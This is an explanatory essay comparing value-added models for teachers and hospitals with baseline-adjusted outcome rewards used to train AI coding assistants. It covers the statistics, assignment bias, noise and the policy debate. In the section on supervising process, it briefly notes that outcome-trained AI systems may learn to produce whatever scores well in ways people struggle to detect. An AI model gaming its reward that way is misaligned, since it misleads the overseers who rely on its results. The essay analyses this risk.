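# Lessons from value-added models for judging AI outputs by baseline-adjusted outcomes

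## How value-added scores and outcome rewards work

A value-added model is a statistical method for judging a teacher, school or hospital by its results, after adjusting for the people it served. The statistician predicts how each pupil or patient would have fared with an average teacher, school or hospital, subtracts the prediction from the actual result, and averages the differences. Several American school districts evaluate teachers this way, and health services use a similar method called risk adjustment to compare hospitals. The same calculation can be applied to an AI system if people can observe what happens after its outputs are used, such as whether a developer keeps a suggested edit or a customer returns with a complaint.

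We subtract a baseline because raw results reflect both the quality of the work and the difficulty of the cases. Schools seldom assign pupils to teachers at random, so a class's average test score reflects parents, earlier schooling and many other influences as well as this year's teacher. Sanders and Horn (1994), in *The Tennessee Value-Added Assessment System (TVAAS)*, called such averages "seriously biased" for this reason. The same problem arose in 1986, when the federal agency in charge of Medicare published death rates for American hospitals without adjusting for how sick the patients were. *A Comparison of Administrative and Physiologic Predictive Models* reports that the raw rates soon proved misleading.

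Merge rates for AI coding agents also vary with the type of task. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) examines 7,156 pull requests, which are proposed changes that a software project's maintainers merge or turn down, from five agents. Maintainers merged 82.1% of documentation changes but only 66.1% of new features. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers the full collection of 33,596 requests from which that sample came, and reports merge rates from 84% for documentation down to 55% for performance work. The agents also did different work. Bug fixes made up 41.6% of GitHub Copilot's requests, while features made up 52.5% of Claude Code's. Devin had a much lower overall merge rate than OpenAI's Codex (61.6% against 77.9%) but a higher one on test-writing (64.7% against 59.6%). Task mix cannot explain the whole gap, though, because on bug fixes alone, maintainers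 merged 83.0% of Codex's requests and 45.6% of Devin's.

### Where the method came from

*Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I* (Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, 2013) credits the economists Eric Hanushek and Richard Murnane with pioneering value-added models in the 1970s. Hanushek's *Teacher Characteristics and Gains in Student Achievement* (1971) opened by asking "do teachers count?" and looked for the answer in the records of individual third graders in one school district. Earlier studies had lacked accurate histories of what each child had received.

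The version that reached schools came from William Sanders, a statistician at the University of Tennessee. He had read that student test data could not be used to assess teachers, and thought the reasons given were poor. According to Education Week (2000), he and a colleague, Robert McLean, wrote to the governor's office proposing a "mixed model", a technique that a Cornell animal breeder had developed. Breeders who want to know what a bull contributes to his daughters' milk yield have to remove the effects of the herd, the feed and the year. Sanders similarly wanted to remove the effects of home and neighbourhood when assessing teachers.

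Sanders followed each child over time. An earlier research team had listed forty-four background variables that bear on achievement, and Sanders and Horn thought no district could realistically collect them all. They argued that most of those variables would not need to be measured if the system looked at how much each child gained, because the child "serves as his or her own 'control'". In the first trial, which used three years of scores from Knox County, teacher and school effects were measurable and tended to persist from year to year. A state law that took effect in July 1992 made the system official, with public reports on districts and schools and confidential ones on teachers.

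Hospital comparisons need the same correction. In *Development of a data-driven case-mix adjustment model for comparison of hospital performance*, Würdemann, Elfrink and colleagues (2022) used age, sex, type of fracture, mobility and general health to predict the chance of dying within 30 days for each of 39,374 hip-fracture patients in 64 Dutch hospitals. Based on these factors alone, expected mortality ranged from 3.8% at one hospital to 11.1% at another. They then divided observed deaths by expected deaths, so a ratio above 1 means more patients died than their condition would predict. School comparisons subtract expected results from observed ones, while hospital comparisons often divide, but the logic is the same. After adjustment, eight hospitals had significantly high mortality, including five that had not stood out before.

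### The calculation

RAND's *Value-Added Modeling* explains the procedure with an imaginary sixth-grade mathematics teacher, Mr. Johnson. Statisticians use his pupils' fifth-grade scores and some facts about their backgrounds to predict each pupil's sixth-grade score. That prediction is the baseline. The actual score minus the baseline is the residual, and the average residual across the class is Mr. Johnson's value-added score. This score estimates his value-added, which is his causal effect on pupils' scores relative to an average teacher. The unit is whatever receives the value-added score, such as a teacher, a hospital or a version of an AI model.

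Suppose developers normally keep 90% of a coding assistant's edits on easy tasks and 50% on hard ones, counting an edit as kept if it is still in the code some fixed time later. The company has two releases of the model in use. Easy tasks happen to make up 70% of release A's tasks but only 30% of release B's. Release A is average, and release B is better by 2 percentage points on both kinds of task.

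| | Release A | Release B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of easy tasks | 70% | 30% |
| Keep rate, easy tasks | 90% | 92% |
| Keep rate, hard tasks | 50% | 52% |
| Raw keep rate | 78% | 64% |
| Baseline for its task mix | 78% | 62% |
| Adjusted score | 0 | +2 |

B's raw keep rate is 14 points lower than A's. But an average release would have scored 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 50 = 62% on B's tasks, and B beat that baseline by 2 points. A's score equaled its own baseline.

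A score depends on its baseline, and the most important choice in building one is which facts to include. Würdemann and colleagues include only characteristics that the hospital's care cannot influence, and the same rule applies to the coding assistant. Its baseline should include task difficulty, which was settled before the model did anything, but not the length of the edit. If edit length were included, a release that writes bloated edits, which developers then delete, would have that fault adjusted out of its score.

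Choosing which facts to include in the baseline is partly a policy decision, even when those facts were all fixed in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *Value-Added Modeling for Teacher Effectiveness* (2012) gives the example of family poverty. Including it avoids blaming teachers for something they don't control, but also sets a lower expectation for poor children.

Estimating how much each fact matters can introduce a subtler error. Suppose the company doesn't know the normal keep rates and estimates them by pooling equal numbers of edits from A and B. The pooled rates are 90.6% on easy tasks and 51.4% on hard ones. B did most of the hard tasks, so the pooled rate for hard tasks includes part of B's superiority. The adjusted scores come out at about −0.8 and +0.8, a gap of 1.7 points instead of the true 2. Chetty and colleagues avoid this by estimating the weight of each pupil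 characteristic from differences among pupils of the same teacher. In the example, the keep rates for easy and hard tasks differ by exactly 40 points within each release, and adjusting by that figure recovers the full 2-point difference. The refinement made little difference in Chetty and colleagues' school data, where scores computed with and without it had a correlation of 0.98.

The last choice is the comparison group. Chetty and colleagues set the average teacher's value-added at zero, and most systems do something similar, so the score is relative. If every release improved by 5 points and the company recomputed its baseline, no adjusted score would change. RAND likewise says that no particular value-added score marks acceptable performance by a teacher.

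Tennessee sought a firmer baseline by comparing its schools' gains with the average gain in a national sample. *The Measure of Education* (Baker and Xu, 1995), a review for the state's Comptroller, describes problems with this approach. In social studies, the national norm was a gain of 10 points in sixth grade but only 4 in seventh. Tennessee's sixth graders gained 5.4 points and its seventh graders 13.2, so the state's sixth-grade teaching was rated at 54% of the norm and its seventh-grade teaching at over 330%. Odd national norms seem a more likely explanation than superb seventh-grade teaching.

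### What an average residual contains

A score of +2 need not mean that the unit is 2 points better than average. An average residual is a sum of four things:

average residual = true effect + lasting assignment bias + passing assignment bias + noise

The true effect is the value-added, the 2 points by which B really is better at producing edits that developers keep. Even if we knew this effect exactly, we still wouldn't know whether B is better at producing good software. A release could gain 2 points by making edits that are hard to notice, and an edit that survives a week may cause problems a year later.

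Lasting assignment bias arises when a unit keeps getting cases that are easier or harder than the baseline predicts. Suppose the company offers B mainly to customers with old, tangled code, where developers would keep only 45% of an average release's edits on hard tasks. The baseline is still 50%, which is 5 points too high on 70% of B's cases. This lowers B's score by 3.5 points, to −1.5. Collecting more edits will not help, because they will come from the same customers. The dispute over teacher scores has mostly been about whether the recorded facts capture enough about who gets which cases.

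Passing assignment bias is the same mismatch, but temporary. For example, a large customer starts a difficult migration during B's first two weeks and sends B a run of unusually hard jobs. B's score dips and then recovers. Because of this bias, a unit can have a good year followed by a poor one without changing, so evaluators have to decide how long to observe a unit before trusting its score.

Noise is everything else that affects outcomes and has nothing to do with the unit or with who was assigned to it. For example, a developer may delete a good edit because the feature was cancelled. Chetty and colleagues separate noise that affects pupils individually from shocks that affect a whole class, such as a disruption on the day of the test. The distinction matters when counting cases, because individual noise averages out as a class gets bigger but a shared shock does not. Reliability is how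 much of the spread in scores remains once noise is set aside.

The statistician, however, sees only the sum. For example, Scotts Hill School, on a county line in western Tennessee, took children from both counties. They shared one staff, and the principal balanced every classroom by sex and earlier test scores. The state computed a separate value-added score for each county's children, and Baker and Xu found that the scores differed. In fourth-grade language, children from Decatur County had gained 2.1 points and children from Henderson County 15.7.

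Baker and Xu suspected that the children differed in ways the model had missed, which would be assignment bias. Sanders replied that the school aimed its teaching at lower achievers, more of whom came from Decatur County. If Sanders was right, the gap was a true effect, because the school served one group better.

Noise deserves more consideration than either side gave it. Baker and Xu counted three of the six grades as showing a significant difference, but they divided each gap by the larger of the two standard errors. The usual test combines both errors, and if the two estimates are independent, only the fourth-grade gap then reaches the conventional threshold, and barely. The gap also reverses in fifth grade, where the Decatur children were ahead, 39.3 points to 26.5. A steady difference between the two counties' children would not produce that reversal. Still, the two scores can't settle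 the matter without outside evidence, ideally from assigning cases at random.

### Outcome rewards and policy gradients

The residual can be used to train a model as well as to score it. An outcome reward is a training signal computed from what happened after someone used an output, rather than from a person's or program's inspection of the output itself.

For example, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the code-editor company Cursor trained Tab, a model that suggests a developer's next edit as they type. In their simplified version, the model receives a reward of 0.75 if the developer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the developer rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. This is higher than the reward for showing nothing only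 when p is above 25%.

The training method is called a policy gradient. The model's behaviour is partly random, so it sometimes acts differently in similar situations. The trainer records each action and the reward that followed, adjusts the model's weights to make highly rewarded actions more likely and poorly rewarded ones less likely, then repeats the cycle with fresh data. After this training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes over the same amount of typing, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the gain was in fewer interruptions. Much of the higher rate could come from making no suggestion in hard cases, so it doesn't show that Tab became 28% better at predicting what developers want.

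The basic algorithm goes back to Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, who named it REINFORCE. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) spells out the acronym, in which the "O" and "R" stand for "offset reinforcement": the trainer subtracts a baseline from the reward before using it. In the notation of Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Variance*, each sampled output y to a prompt x pushes the weights by

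(r(x, y) − b(x)) × ∇ log π(y | x)

The second factor is the direction in which to move the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce y. The first factor determines how far to move them, and whether to go in that direction or the opposite one. The reward is r and the baseline is b, which is usually the average reward the model can expect on that prompt. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) describes this baseline as the one that minimises the noise in training, but Zeng and colleagues add that the exact minimum also depends on the size of the second factor. Calculating that size takes a lot of computation, so practitioners generally ignore it.

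Reinforcement learning researchers call reward minus baseline the "advantage". Like a residual, it is the actual outcome minus the outcome expected for that case. Suppose the coding assistant from the earlier example gets a reward of 1 for a kept edit and 0 for a deleted one, with baselines of 0.5 for hard tasks and 0.9 for easy ones. A kept edit on a hard task then scores +0.5, but a kept edit on an easy task scores only +0.1, because developers would probably have kept whatever the model wrote. A deleted edit on an easy task scores −0.9. An analyst would average these numbers to score the release, while a trainer would use each one to update the model.

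In value-added scores, a teacher's baseline represents an average teacher, whereas the baseline in training is the model's own current average on that prompt, so it rises as the model improves. Baseline errors also have different effects in the two uses. An analyst who gets the baseline wrong for one release's cases misjudges that release. In training, an inaccurate baseline adds noise but doesn't bias the direction of learning, as long as it doesn't depend on the output being judged. However, a reward that is itself distorted by who happened to be using the model can still bias learning.

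When the task is a math problem with a checkable answer, the trainer can have the model attempt it several times and use the average reward as the baseline. Popular methods such as GRPO and RLOO do roughly this, often with 16 attempts or fewer, as Zeng and colleagues note. But a developer in the middle of a job normally sees only one edit, so the trainer has to predict the baseline from what is known about the task and the user. School statisticians have always had to predict their baselines too.

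### Outputs, releases and training methods

With AI systems, it is easy to lose track of what is being judged. It could be a single output, but its residual is very weak evidence of its quality. An edit on a hard task can only score +0.5 or −0.5, so even an average edit will get one or the other. Policy-gradient training can tolerate this noise because it sums many small updates, and their errors tend to cancel. Someone deciding whether to trust one particular edit has only one residual, with no others to average out its error.

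A model release is closer to a teacher or a hospital because it handles many cases, so its average residual can in principle show a steady difference from other releases. A company can also run an A/B test, which school districts can rarely do, and give each user one of two versions at random. Both versions then face the same mix of tasks on average, so the raw difference between them needs no adjustment.

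In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report a test of this kind on Composer, Cursor's larger coding model. The company turns users' reactions into rewards, retrains the model, checks it against internal tests and can ship a new version about every five hours. In A/B testing of Composer 1.5, the measure of edits persisting in the codebase rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Delays also fell by 10.3%, which may explain some of the improvement in users' reactions.

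Those figures compare versions of a model, but the post offers them as evidence for a training method. A method is judged by the releases it tends to produce, and any one release also reflects its starting point, its data and some luck. If one method had produced release A and another release B, the 2-point gap between them would be a single comparison of the methods, however many million edits it was based on. One would want several releases from each method before crediting either with the difference.

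## The main views on acting on adjusted outcomes

Two people can agree on how to compute a value-added score and still disagree about whether a district should dismiss a teacher because of it. Most of the arguments date from around 2010. The Obama administration had made support for rigorous teacher evaluation a condition of entry to its Race to the Top grant competition (Glazerman, Loeb and colleagues, *Evaluating Teachers*, Brookings Institution, 2010). In August 2010 the Los Angeles Times used test data to name the city's best and worst third- to fifth-grade teachers. Economists, statisticians and education researchers took sides, and several of their arguments have since reappeared in debates over how to train AI systems.

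### Imperfect scores can beat the alternatives

Supporters of acting on value-added scores start from how districts choose teachers without them. Federal law required teachers of core subjects to hold a state certificate, and most districts then routinely gave tenure after two or three years. Gordon, Kane and Staiger (2006), in *Identifying Effective Teachers Using Performance on the Job*, tested whether certified teachers got better results, using mathematics results from about 9,400 Los Angeles classrooms a year between 2000 and 2003. Within the same school, similar pupils did about equally well with certified and uncertified teachers. But teachers within each group differed a great deal. The gap between a teacher at the 75th percentile and the median teacher was about five times the gap between the certified and uncertified averages.

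Results on the job predicted much more. Gordon and colleagues ranked new teachers by their pupils' adjusted scores over two years, then looked at how their pupils did in the third. Pupils of teachers from the bottom quarter fell 5 percentile points behind similar pupils, while pupils of teachers from the top quarter moved 5 points ahead. They proposed letting more people into teaching without a certificate and, by default, refusing tenure to the bottom quarter after two years. A principal could still keep such a teacher, but only with the district's permission and after telling parents.

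They also estimated that the teachers who stayed would be about 1.5 percentile points better on average, but that the district would need more beginners, who do about 4 points worse than teachers with two years' experience. The extra beginners would make up 3% of the workforce and experienced teachers 88%, so the net gain would be 0.88 × 1.5 − 0.03 × 4, or 1.2 points a year. Over twelve years of school this would add up to 14 points if the gains lasted, which they admitted nobody had tested.

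Hanushek (2009), in *Teacher Deselection*, asked a similar question about removing the least effective teachers. In a later article, *Use of value added in teacher policy measures*, he estimated that replacing the bottom 5 to 8% with average teachers would bring American pupils up to the level of Canada's. In a school of 30 teachers that means two or three people, and in his experience everyone there already knows who they are. His case therefore doesn't need precise scores, and he says that value-added should never be the sole basis for a decision. He argues that having no policy "translates to a 100 percent error rate", so he rejects doing nothing while waiting for a better measure.

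Glazerman and colleagues answer critics of value-added scores by comparing the scores with other measures that people use. A teacher's score in one year usually has a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4 with the next year's. At 0.35, only about a third of the teachers in the top quarter would be there again a year later, compared with a quarter by chance. But scores on the SAT, a college admission test, also have a correlation of 0.35 with first-year grades, and baseball players' batting averages have a correlation of 0.36 from one season to the next. Colleges and baseball clubs still use them because even a modest prediction is better than ignoring the information. The group argues that teachers' credentials and experience predict far worse than value-added does.

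The group also cites a simulation of budget cuts in New York City. In the simulation, laying off the newest teachers removed good and bad ones alike, while laying off those with the lowest value-added removed the bottom of the range. Using principals' ratings worked better than using seniority but not nearly as well as using value-added. However, the graph the group reproduces measures effectiveness by the same kind of score used to pick the teachers, so value-added was almost certain to come out ahead. Gordon and colleagues' comparison is fairer because it tests how well the scores predict results in a later year.

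Glazerman and colleagues also argue that caution harms pupils, because a district that seldom dismisses good teachers also keeps many poor ones. Suppose a company has 100 candidate releases of its coding assistant, 20 of them worse than the version in use. A noisy score flags 12 of the 20 bad releases and 12 of the 80 that are fine, so half of the flags are wrong. If the company holds back every flagged release, the share of bad releases among those it ships still falls from 20% to 8 in 76, or about 11%. The same policy applied to teachers would wrongly dismiss 12 people, while a company that shelves a good release loses some money and time. The argument is therefore stronger for software than for people.

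In AI, the alternatives to outcomes are human raters and simulations. David Silver and Richard Sutton argue in their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that a model trained on raters' opinions can't surpass what the raters recognise as good, because raters judge an answer without seeing its consequences. They want rewards based on those consequences, such as exam results or error rates. Jackson and colleagues at Cursor make a related argument against simulation. A company can reproduce a developer's computer quite faithfully for training, but simulating the developer is much harder and introduces errors, which training on real users removes. If the reward truly captures what users want, they write, then raising it "by definition, leads to a better model". Critics of outcome scores mostly dispute that the reward captures what users want.

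### Scores partly record who was assigned to whom

A baseline can adjust only for what was recorded, but principals also know things about children that aren't in the records. A principal may assign restless children to the teacher who handles them best, or give in to parents who insist on a particular classroom. If this unrecorded information also predicts how much a child will learn this year, and the principal assigns children the same way every year, the assignments will lastingly bias the teacher's score.

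Jesse Rothstein (2010), in *Teacher Quality in Educational Production*, looked for signs of this in North Carolina by testing whether fifth-grade teachers appeared to affect what their pupils had learned in fourth grade. He found strong apparent effects, even though teachers cannot affect what pupils learned before joining their class. Baker, Barton and colleagues (2010), in *Problems with the use of student test scores to evaluate teachers*, took this kind of result to mean that the scores reflect factors other than teachers' effectiveness.

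Rothstein was more cautious in *Effects of value-added policies* (2012), where he wrote that his earlier work was consistent with large bias or with almost none. Later studies, including Chetty and colleagues', had narrowed the range, but he thought their margins of error were still too wide to settle the question. On this view, a district that acts on the scores is assuming something about their bias that the studies haven't established.

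Rothstein also thinks much of the research is on an easier question than the one districts face. Researchers usually compare teachers within a school, where pupils might be assigned to classrooms more or less at random. A district deciding on bonuses or dismissals has to compare teachers across schools too, and families don't choose schools at random.

Adjusting for the school doesn't solve the problem. In *Evaluating Value-Added Models for Teacher Accountability*, a study from the research organisation RAND, McCaffrey, Lockwood and colleagues (2003) explain that a model that leaves out school effects gives teachers credit for a well-run school. But if good teachers cluster in certain schools, including school effects gives those schools credit for their teachers, so the analyst has to choose which error to risk. The coding company would face an extreme form of this if release B served only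 customers with old, tangled code and release A served everyone else. Adjusting for the type of customer would then make it impossible to compare the two releases.

The timing of tests can also make the baseline wrong, even when principals show no favouritism. Most schools test once a year, in spring, so the gain from one test to the next includes a summer when the teacher wasn't there. Baker and colleagues report that children from poorer families lose more reading ability over the summer than others, while middle-income children may gain. In the research they cite, three-quarters of the schools in the bottom fifth would have moved out of it if the ranking had accounted for learning outside school.

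### Scores suit groups better than individuals

Some statisticians accept value-added scores for research but distrust them for judging one person. The American Statistical Association's *ASA Statement on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment* (2014) is often cited for its reasons for caution, but it expressly declines to "promote or condemn specific uses". In a post titled *ASA Statement on Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment*, Wasserstein (2014), the association's director, mentions a letter from an education writer calling the statement "spineless".

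The association notes that in most studies teachers account for only 1 to 14% of the variation in pupils' test scores. Even a small share can matter, because a share of variance is the square of the effect in standard deviations. Shares of 1 to 14% mean that a teacher one standard deviation better than average raises scores by about 0.1 to 0.37 standard deviations. Hanushek's estimate of 0.13 to 0.17 within a school works out at 2 to 3% of the variance, so he and the association roughly agree on the size of the effect. Hanushek totals the effect over the working lives of a class of 30 and finds that a teacher at the 75th percentile raises the class's lifetime income by about $430,000. The association asks how easily anyone could separate so small a share from everything else that affects test scores.

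It also warns, from experience in industrial quality control, that reacting to chance variation can make results worse. Suppose the coding assistant's true keep rate is steady, but its weekly score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the engineers retune the model each Monday to cancel last week's deviation, they make the true keep rate vary too. Each new score then contains its own chance error minus the previous week's, so the variance doubles from 4 to 8 and the standard deviation rises to 2.8 points.

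Averaging over many teachers reduces chance error. If each teacher's score has a chance error of about 5 points, the average for 25 graduates of one training programme has an error of about 1 point. The association therefore suggests using the models to evaluate policies and training programmes. It adds that more years of data will not help where a model systematically undervalues teachers of certain pupils. Averaging over teachers does not remove this bias either if a programme's graduates mostly work in one kind of school. In a 2015 statement, the American Educational Research Association extended its warnings about the models to the evaluation of teacher-training programmes.

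McCaffrey and colleagues similarly distinguish whether teachers differ from which teachers are better. They thought the studies available in 2003, despite their flaws, showed that teachers differ in their effects and that those effects persist. Ranking teachers takes far more precision. In one small example, they could distinguish only about a third of the teachers from the average, even before allowing for missing data or pupil characteristics outside the model. They judged the evidence "insufficient to support the use of VAM [value-added modelling] for high-stakes decisions". But they said it was not clear that using the scores would do more harm than the test-based systems already in use, which is close to Glazerman and colleagues' position.

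Linda Darling-Hammond, a professor of education at Stanford and one of Baker's co-authors, takes a firmer position. She considers the methods valuable for large-scale studies but seriously flawed for evaluating individual teachers, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Value-Added Measurement*. She was reacting to the publication of teachers' names in Los Angeles. The newspaper itself warned that the margins of error were more than 30 percentile points in mathematics and more than 50 in English.

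On this view, adjusted outcomes would be better suited to comparing AI training methods than to judging single edits. Judging a release falls somewhere between the two, because its millions of edits leave little random error but the association's warning about systematic undervaluation still applies in full.

### Rewarded measures decay

The psychologist Donald Campbell thought that a score changes when people use it to make decisions, whereas all the arguments so far treat it as fixed. His 1979 principle, which Rothstein quotes, is that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". Campbell believed that test scores could be good indicators of achievement under normal teaching, but would stop being so once they became the goal.

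If this is right, what happens where nothing depends on the scores is weak evidence of what will happen once something does. Researchers had studied the properties of value-added models at length, but Rothstein thought they knew very little about the effects of policies that use them. The American Statistical Association has the same reservation. It grants that earlier scores predicted later gains when researchers assigned teachers to classes at random, but notes that the districts involved used the scores only for low-stakes purposes.

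*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gave this worry a formal basis. In its model, an employer does best to pay a fixed wage even when a good, objective measure of output exists and workers respond strongly to it, because most jobs contain several tasks and a bonus for one draws effort away from the rest. Before this, economists had usually explained fixed salaries by the lack of a good measure of output.

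Suppose the coding company employs an engineer to improve its assistant. The keep rate reflects part of her work, but the company doesn't measure the rest, such as making edits secure and easy to maintain. She is willing to work 40 hours a week for her salary and doesn't mind how she divides them, so she spends 20 on each part, as her manager asks. If the value of each part is the square root of the hours she spends on it, so that each extra hour adds less than the last, the total value is √20 + √20, or about 8.9.

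The company now adds a bonus for the keep rate. She works harder, 48 hours a week, and spends all of them on the measured part. That part rises from 4.5 to 6.9, a gain of 55%, and the company's dashboard shows a large improvement, but the total has fallen from 8.9 to 6.9. She would have to work 80 hours a week on the measured part alone to bring the total back to 8.9.

Real workers seldom abandon half their job, and the model allows for this. With one measured task and one unmeasured task, it gives the best bonus for each hour's worth of measured output as

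bonus = (V₁ − d × V₂) / (1 + k)

V₁ is the value of an extra hour on the measured task, V₂ is the value of an extra hour on the unmeasured one, and d is the number of hours the worker takes away from the unmeasured task for each hour she adds to the measured one. The term k grows with the noise in the score and with the worker's dislike of uncertain pay. If V₁ is 10, V₂ is 8 and d is 0.75, the bonus should be 4, not 10, even when the score has no noise (k = 0). If V₂ is 14, the numerator becomes negative and the company should pay no bonus. Collecting more data reduces k but doesn't change the numerator, so even a perfect measure of one task may not justify a bonus.

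Rothstein draws on this literature to recommend how to evaluate workers whose jobs have many parts and who can influence the measure. He favours several measures with low stakes on each, room for human judgement, and a separate process for helping people improve. He would keep a small amount of incentive pay. Hanushek accepts that scores may become less reliable once they have consequences, but believes schools have feasible ways to deal with this, which he doesn't name.

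*Pay for Percentile* (2012), by the economists Gadi Barlevy and Derek Neal, sets out a detailed scheme for ranking each pupil against pupils elsewhere who started at the same level, and paying teachers by how their pupils rank. Ranks need no common scale from year to year, so the authorities could write a completely new test each time, and teachers would have no old papers to drill. A separate, no-stakes test would track how much children were learning. The scheme removes a strong temptation to coach for a particular test, but it still doesn't measure anything that tests leave out.

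For an AI company, the low-stakes option is to track which edits users keep but train the model on something else. Using kept edits as an outcome reward is higher-stakes, because every update to the model's weights then depends on that score.

### Judge the work and not the result

Baker and nine colleagues, several of them specialists in testing, propose that trained supervisors and peers evaluate teachers by observing lessons or recordings, interviewing them, and reviewing lesson plans, assignments and pupils' work. Gains in test scores would play a supplementary part. A pupil's progress depends partly on tutors, other teachers, attendance and parents, whereas an observer looks at what this teacher does. Observation can also show teachers what to change, which the American Statistical Association acknowledges a value-added score cannot do.

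They reject the claim that other employers rely on numbers to judge their staff. They say private-sector managers nearly always judge professional staff through a supervisor's qualitative review and use figures sparingly. Glazerman and colleagues give counterexamples, but these include sewing-machine operators, estate agents and baseball players, whose output is comparatively easy to count. Each side has picked occupations that suit its case, and the comparison doesn't show which of them teaching resembles.

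*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research lab Ought, makes a similar case about AI. It proposes building AI systems out of steps that people can understand and check, and training each step on whether it was done well. It argues that outcomes are a poor guide for long-term work because the results of a research plan or a policy may take years to arrive. A system trained only on outcomes may also learn to produce whatever scores well, and as systems become more capable, people will find it harder to notice when that differs from what they wanted. Someone supervising the coding assistant's process would check whether it had read the relevant files, whether its plan made sense and whether its tests covered the change, without waiting to see if the developer kept the edit.

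Defenders of value-added reply that schools have long inspected teachers and achieved little by it. In one study that Glazerman and colleagues cite, districts with a two-grade scale rated more than 99% of their teachers satisfactory. Baker and colleagues blame that record on principals who supervise as many as 30 teachers with too little time and training, and they want better observers. This makes their proposal more expensive. Rothstein, who also wants more human judgement, thinks it might take one administrator for every ten teachers.

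A second reply is that observers' ratings also depend on which pupils are in the class, and better training doesn't answer it. Whitehurst, Chingos and Lindquist (2014), in *Evaluating Teachers with Classroom Observations*, found that observers gave higher ratings to teachers whose pupils arrived with higher test scores. Steinberg and Garrett (2016), in *Classroom Composition and Measured Teacher Performance*, found the same pattern even after accounting for differences in the teachers' own ability. A lesson goes more smoothly when pupils already know the material. *Evaluating Teachers with Classroom Observations* recommended adjusting the ratings for the pupils in the class. Observation therefore needs a baseline too, which raises the same question of whether the baseline includes the right facts. A person reviewing code would face this problem as well if easy tasks made the assistant's reasoning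 look tidier.

Observation also needs some evidence that it identifies good teaching. The Measures of Effective Teaching project, described in *Have We Identified Effective Teachers?* (Kane, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2013), tested classroom observations, pupil surveys and teachers' past achievement gains by how well each predicted pupils' later gains. This check relies on test scores, so it offers little reassurance to people who prefer observation because they distrust those scores.

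### Where the views part

Nobody in the school dispute wants to dismiss teachers based on a single number, and even Baker and colleagues would give test scores some weight. Much of their remaining disagreement depends on four factual questions.

One question is how much of the difference between scores is noise. Glazerman and colleagues accept a correlation of 0.35 because they are choosing among imperfect predictors. The case for judging only groups relies heavily on the same figure, and would be weaker if a few years of data, or a few million edits, made individual scores stable.

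Rothstein's doubts concern how children are assigned to teachers. Steady scores would not resolve them, since a teacher who always gets the easier children will also have a steady score. Settling them requires comparing the scores' predictions with the outcomes when cases are assigned at random.

Even a score that passed that test might fail once people's pay, or a model's training, depended on it. Campbell's prediction is about how people respond to stakes, so the evidence has to come from schools, hospitals and companies that have attached stakes to scores.

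The last disagreement is over whether early outcomes predict lasting ones. Gordon and colleagues' 14-point gain depends on the assumption that children still retain at eighteen what they learned from a good teacher at eight. Rothstein's North Carolina study found that teachers' measured effects faded quickly and were at best weakly related to their long-run effects, while the American Statistical Association cites studies in which value-added did predict pupils' later results. It is similarly uncertain whether an AI's edits that are kept at first will prove useful in the long run.

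## How much of an adjusted outcome is noise

A correlation of 0.35 between a teacher's scores in two successive years looks low, and people on both sides of the school dispute cite it. To see what it means, suppose each year's score is the teacher's true effect plus some noise. One year's noise is unrelated to the next year's, so the true effect is all that the two scores have in common. Their correlation then equals the reliability of a single year's score:

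reliability = true variance / (true variance + noise variance)

If teachers' scores correlate at 0.35 from one year to the next, about a third of the variance in one year's scores comes from lasting differences between teachers and two-thirds from noise. A district deciding on tenure wants to know how closely a score follows the teacher's true effect. That correlation is the square root of the reliability, or about 0.59, which is higher because only the score is noisy, whereas the year-to-year correlation compares two noisy scores. The same data can therefore support both the claim that most of the variance is noise and the claim that a score is a fairly good guide to a teacher's effect.

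### Pupils, classes and years

To cover shared shocks as well as individual noise, the formula needs a term for each. If a teacher has taught g classes of n pupils each, it becomes

reliability = T / (T + S/g + N/(g × n))

T is the variance of teachers' true effects, S is the variance of the class shocks, and N is the variance of the noise in individual pupils' scores. A bigger class reduces only the last term. Adding another class, usually from another year, also reduces S/g. Each class has its own shock, and good and bad shocks tend to partly cancel when averaged.

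Middle-school teachers take several classes a year, which allowed Chetty and colleagues to estimate all three terms. They credited the teacher with whatever two of her classes had in common in the same year, and counted anything else that a class's pupils shared as a class shock. In mathematics, the standard deviation was 0.134 for teachers, 0.116 for class shocks and 0.466 for individual pupils, where 1 is the standard deviation of pupils' test scores. Putting those figures into the formula gives these reliabilities:

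| Pupils per class | One class | Two classes | Three classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 45% | 62% | 71% |
| 50 | 50% | 67% | 75% |
| No limit | 57% | 73% | 80% |

Seventy-five pupils split across three classes give a reliability of 71%, but the same number in a single class would give only 52%. Adding more pupils to that one class could never raise reliability above 57%.

The formula also assumes that a teacher's true effect never changes, which would make scores seven years apart as closely correlated as scores one year apart. In elementary mathematics, Chetty and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between classes taught one year apart but only 0.25 between classes taught seven years apart, and the correlation stayed roughly level at longer gaps. They concluded that teacher quality has a permanent part and a part that fades over several years, perhaps because teachers change grades,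 curricula or skills. On these figures, the permanent part accounts for a little under 60% of the correlation between successive years (0.25 ÷ 0.43).

Old data are therefore less useful than the formula implies. A district can reduce noise by adding results from seven years ago, but those results partly reflect how the teacher taught before changing. Chetty and colleagues therefore give recent classes more weight. A released AI model stays the same unless the company updates it, but its users and their tasks change.

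### What this does to rankings

*The Inter-Temporal Variability of Teacher Effect Estimates* (McCaffrey, Sass and colleagues, 2009), which shares some authors with RAND's 2003 study, measured how much teachers' rankings change. It used five years of mathematics results from five large Florida districts, leaving out any teacher with fewer than 15 tested pupils in a year. Year-to-year correlations mostly fell between 0.2 and 0.5 for elementary teachers and between 0.3 and 0.7 for middle-school teachers, who have more pupils.

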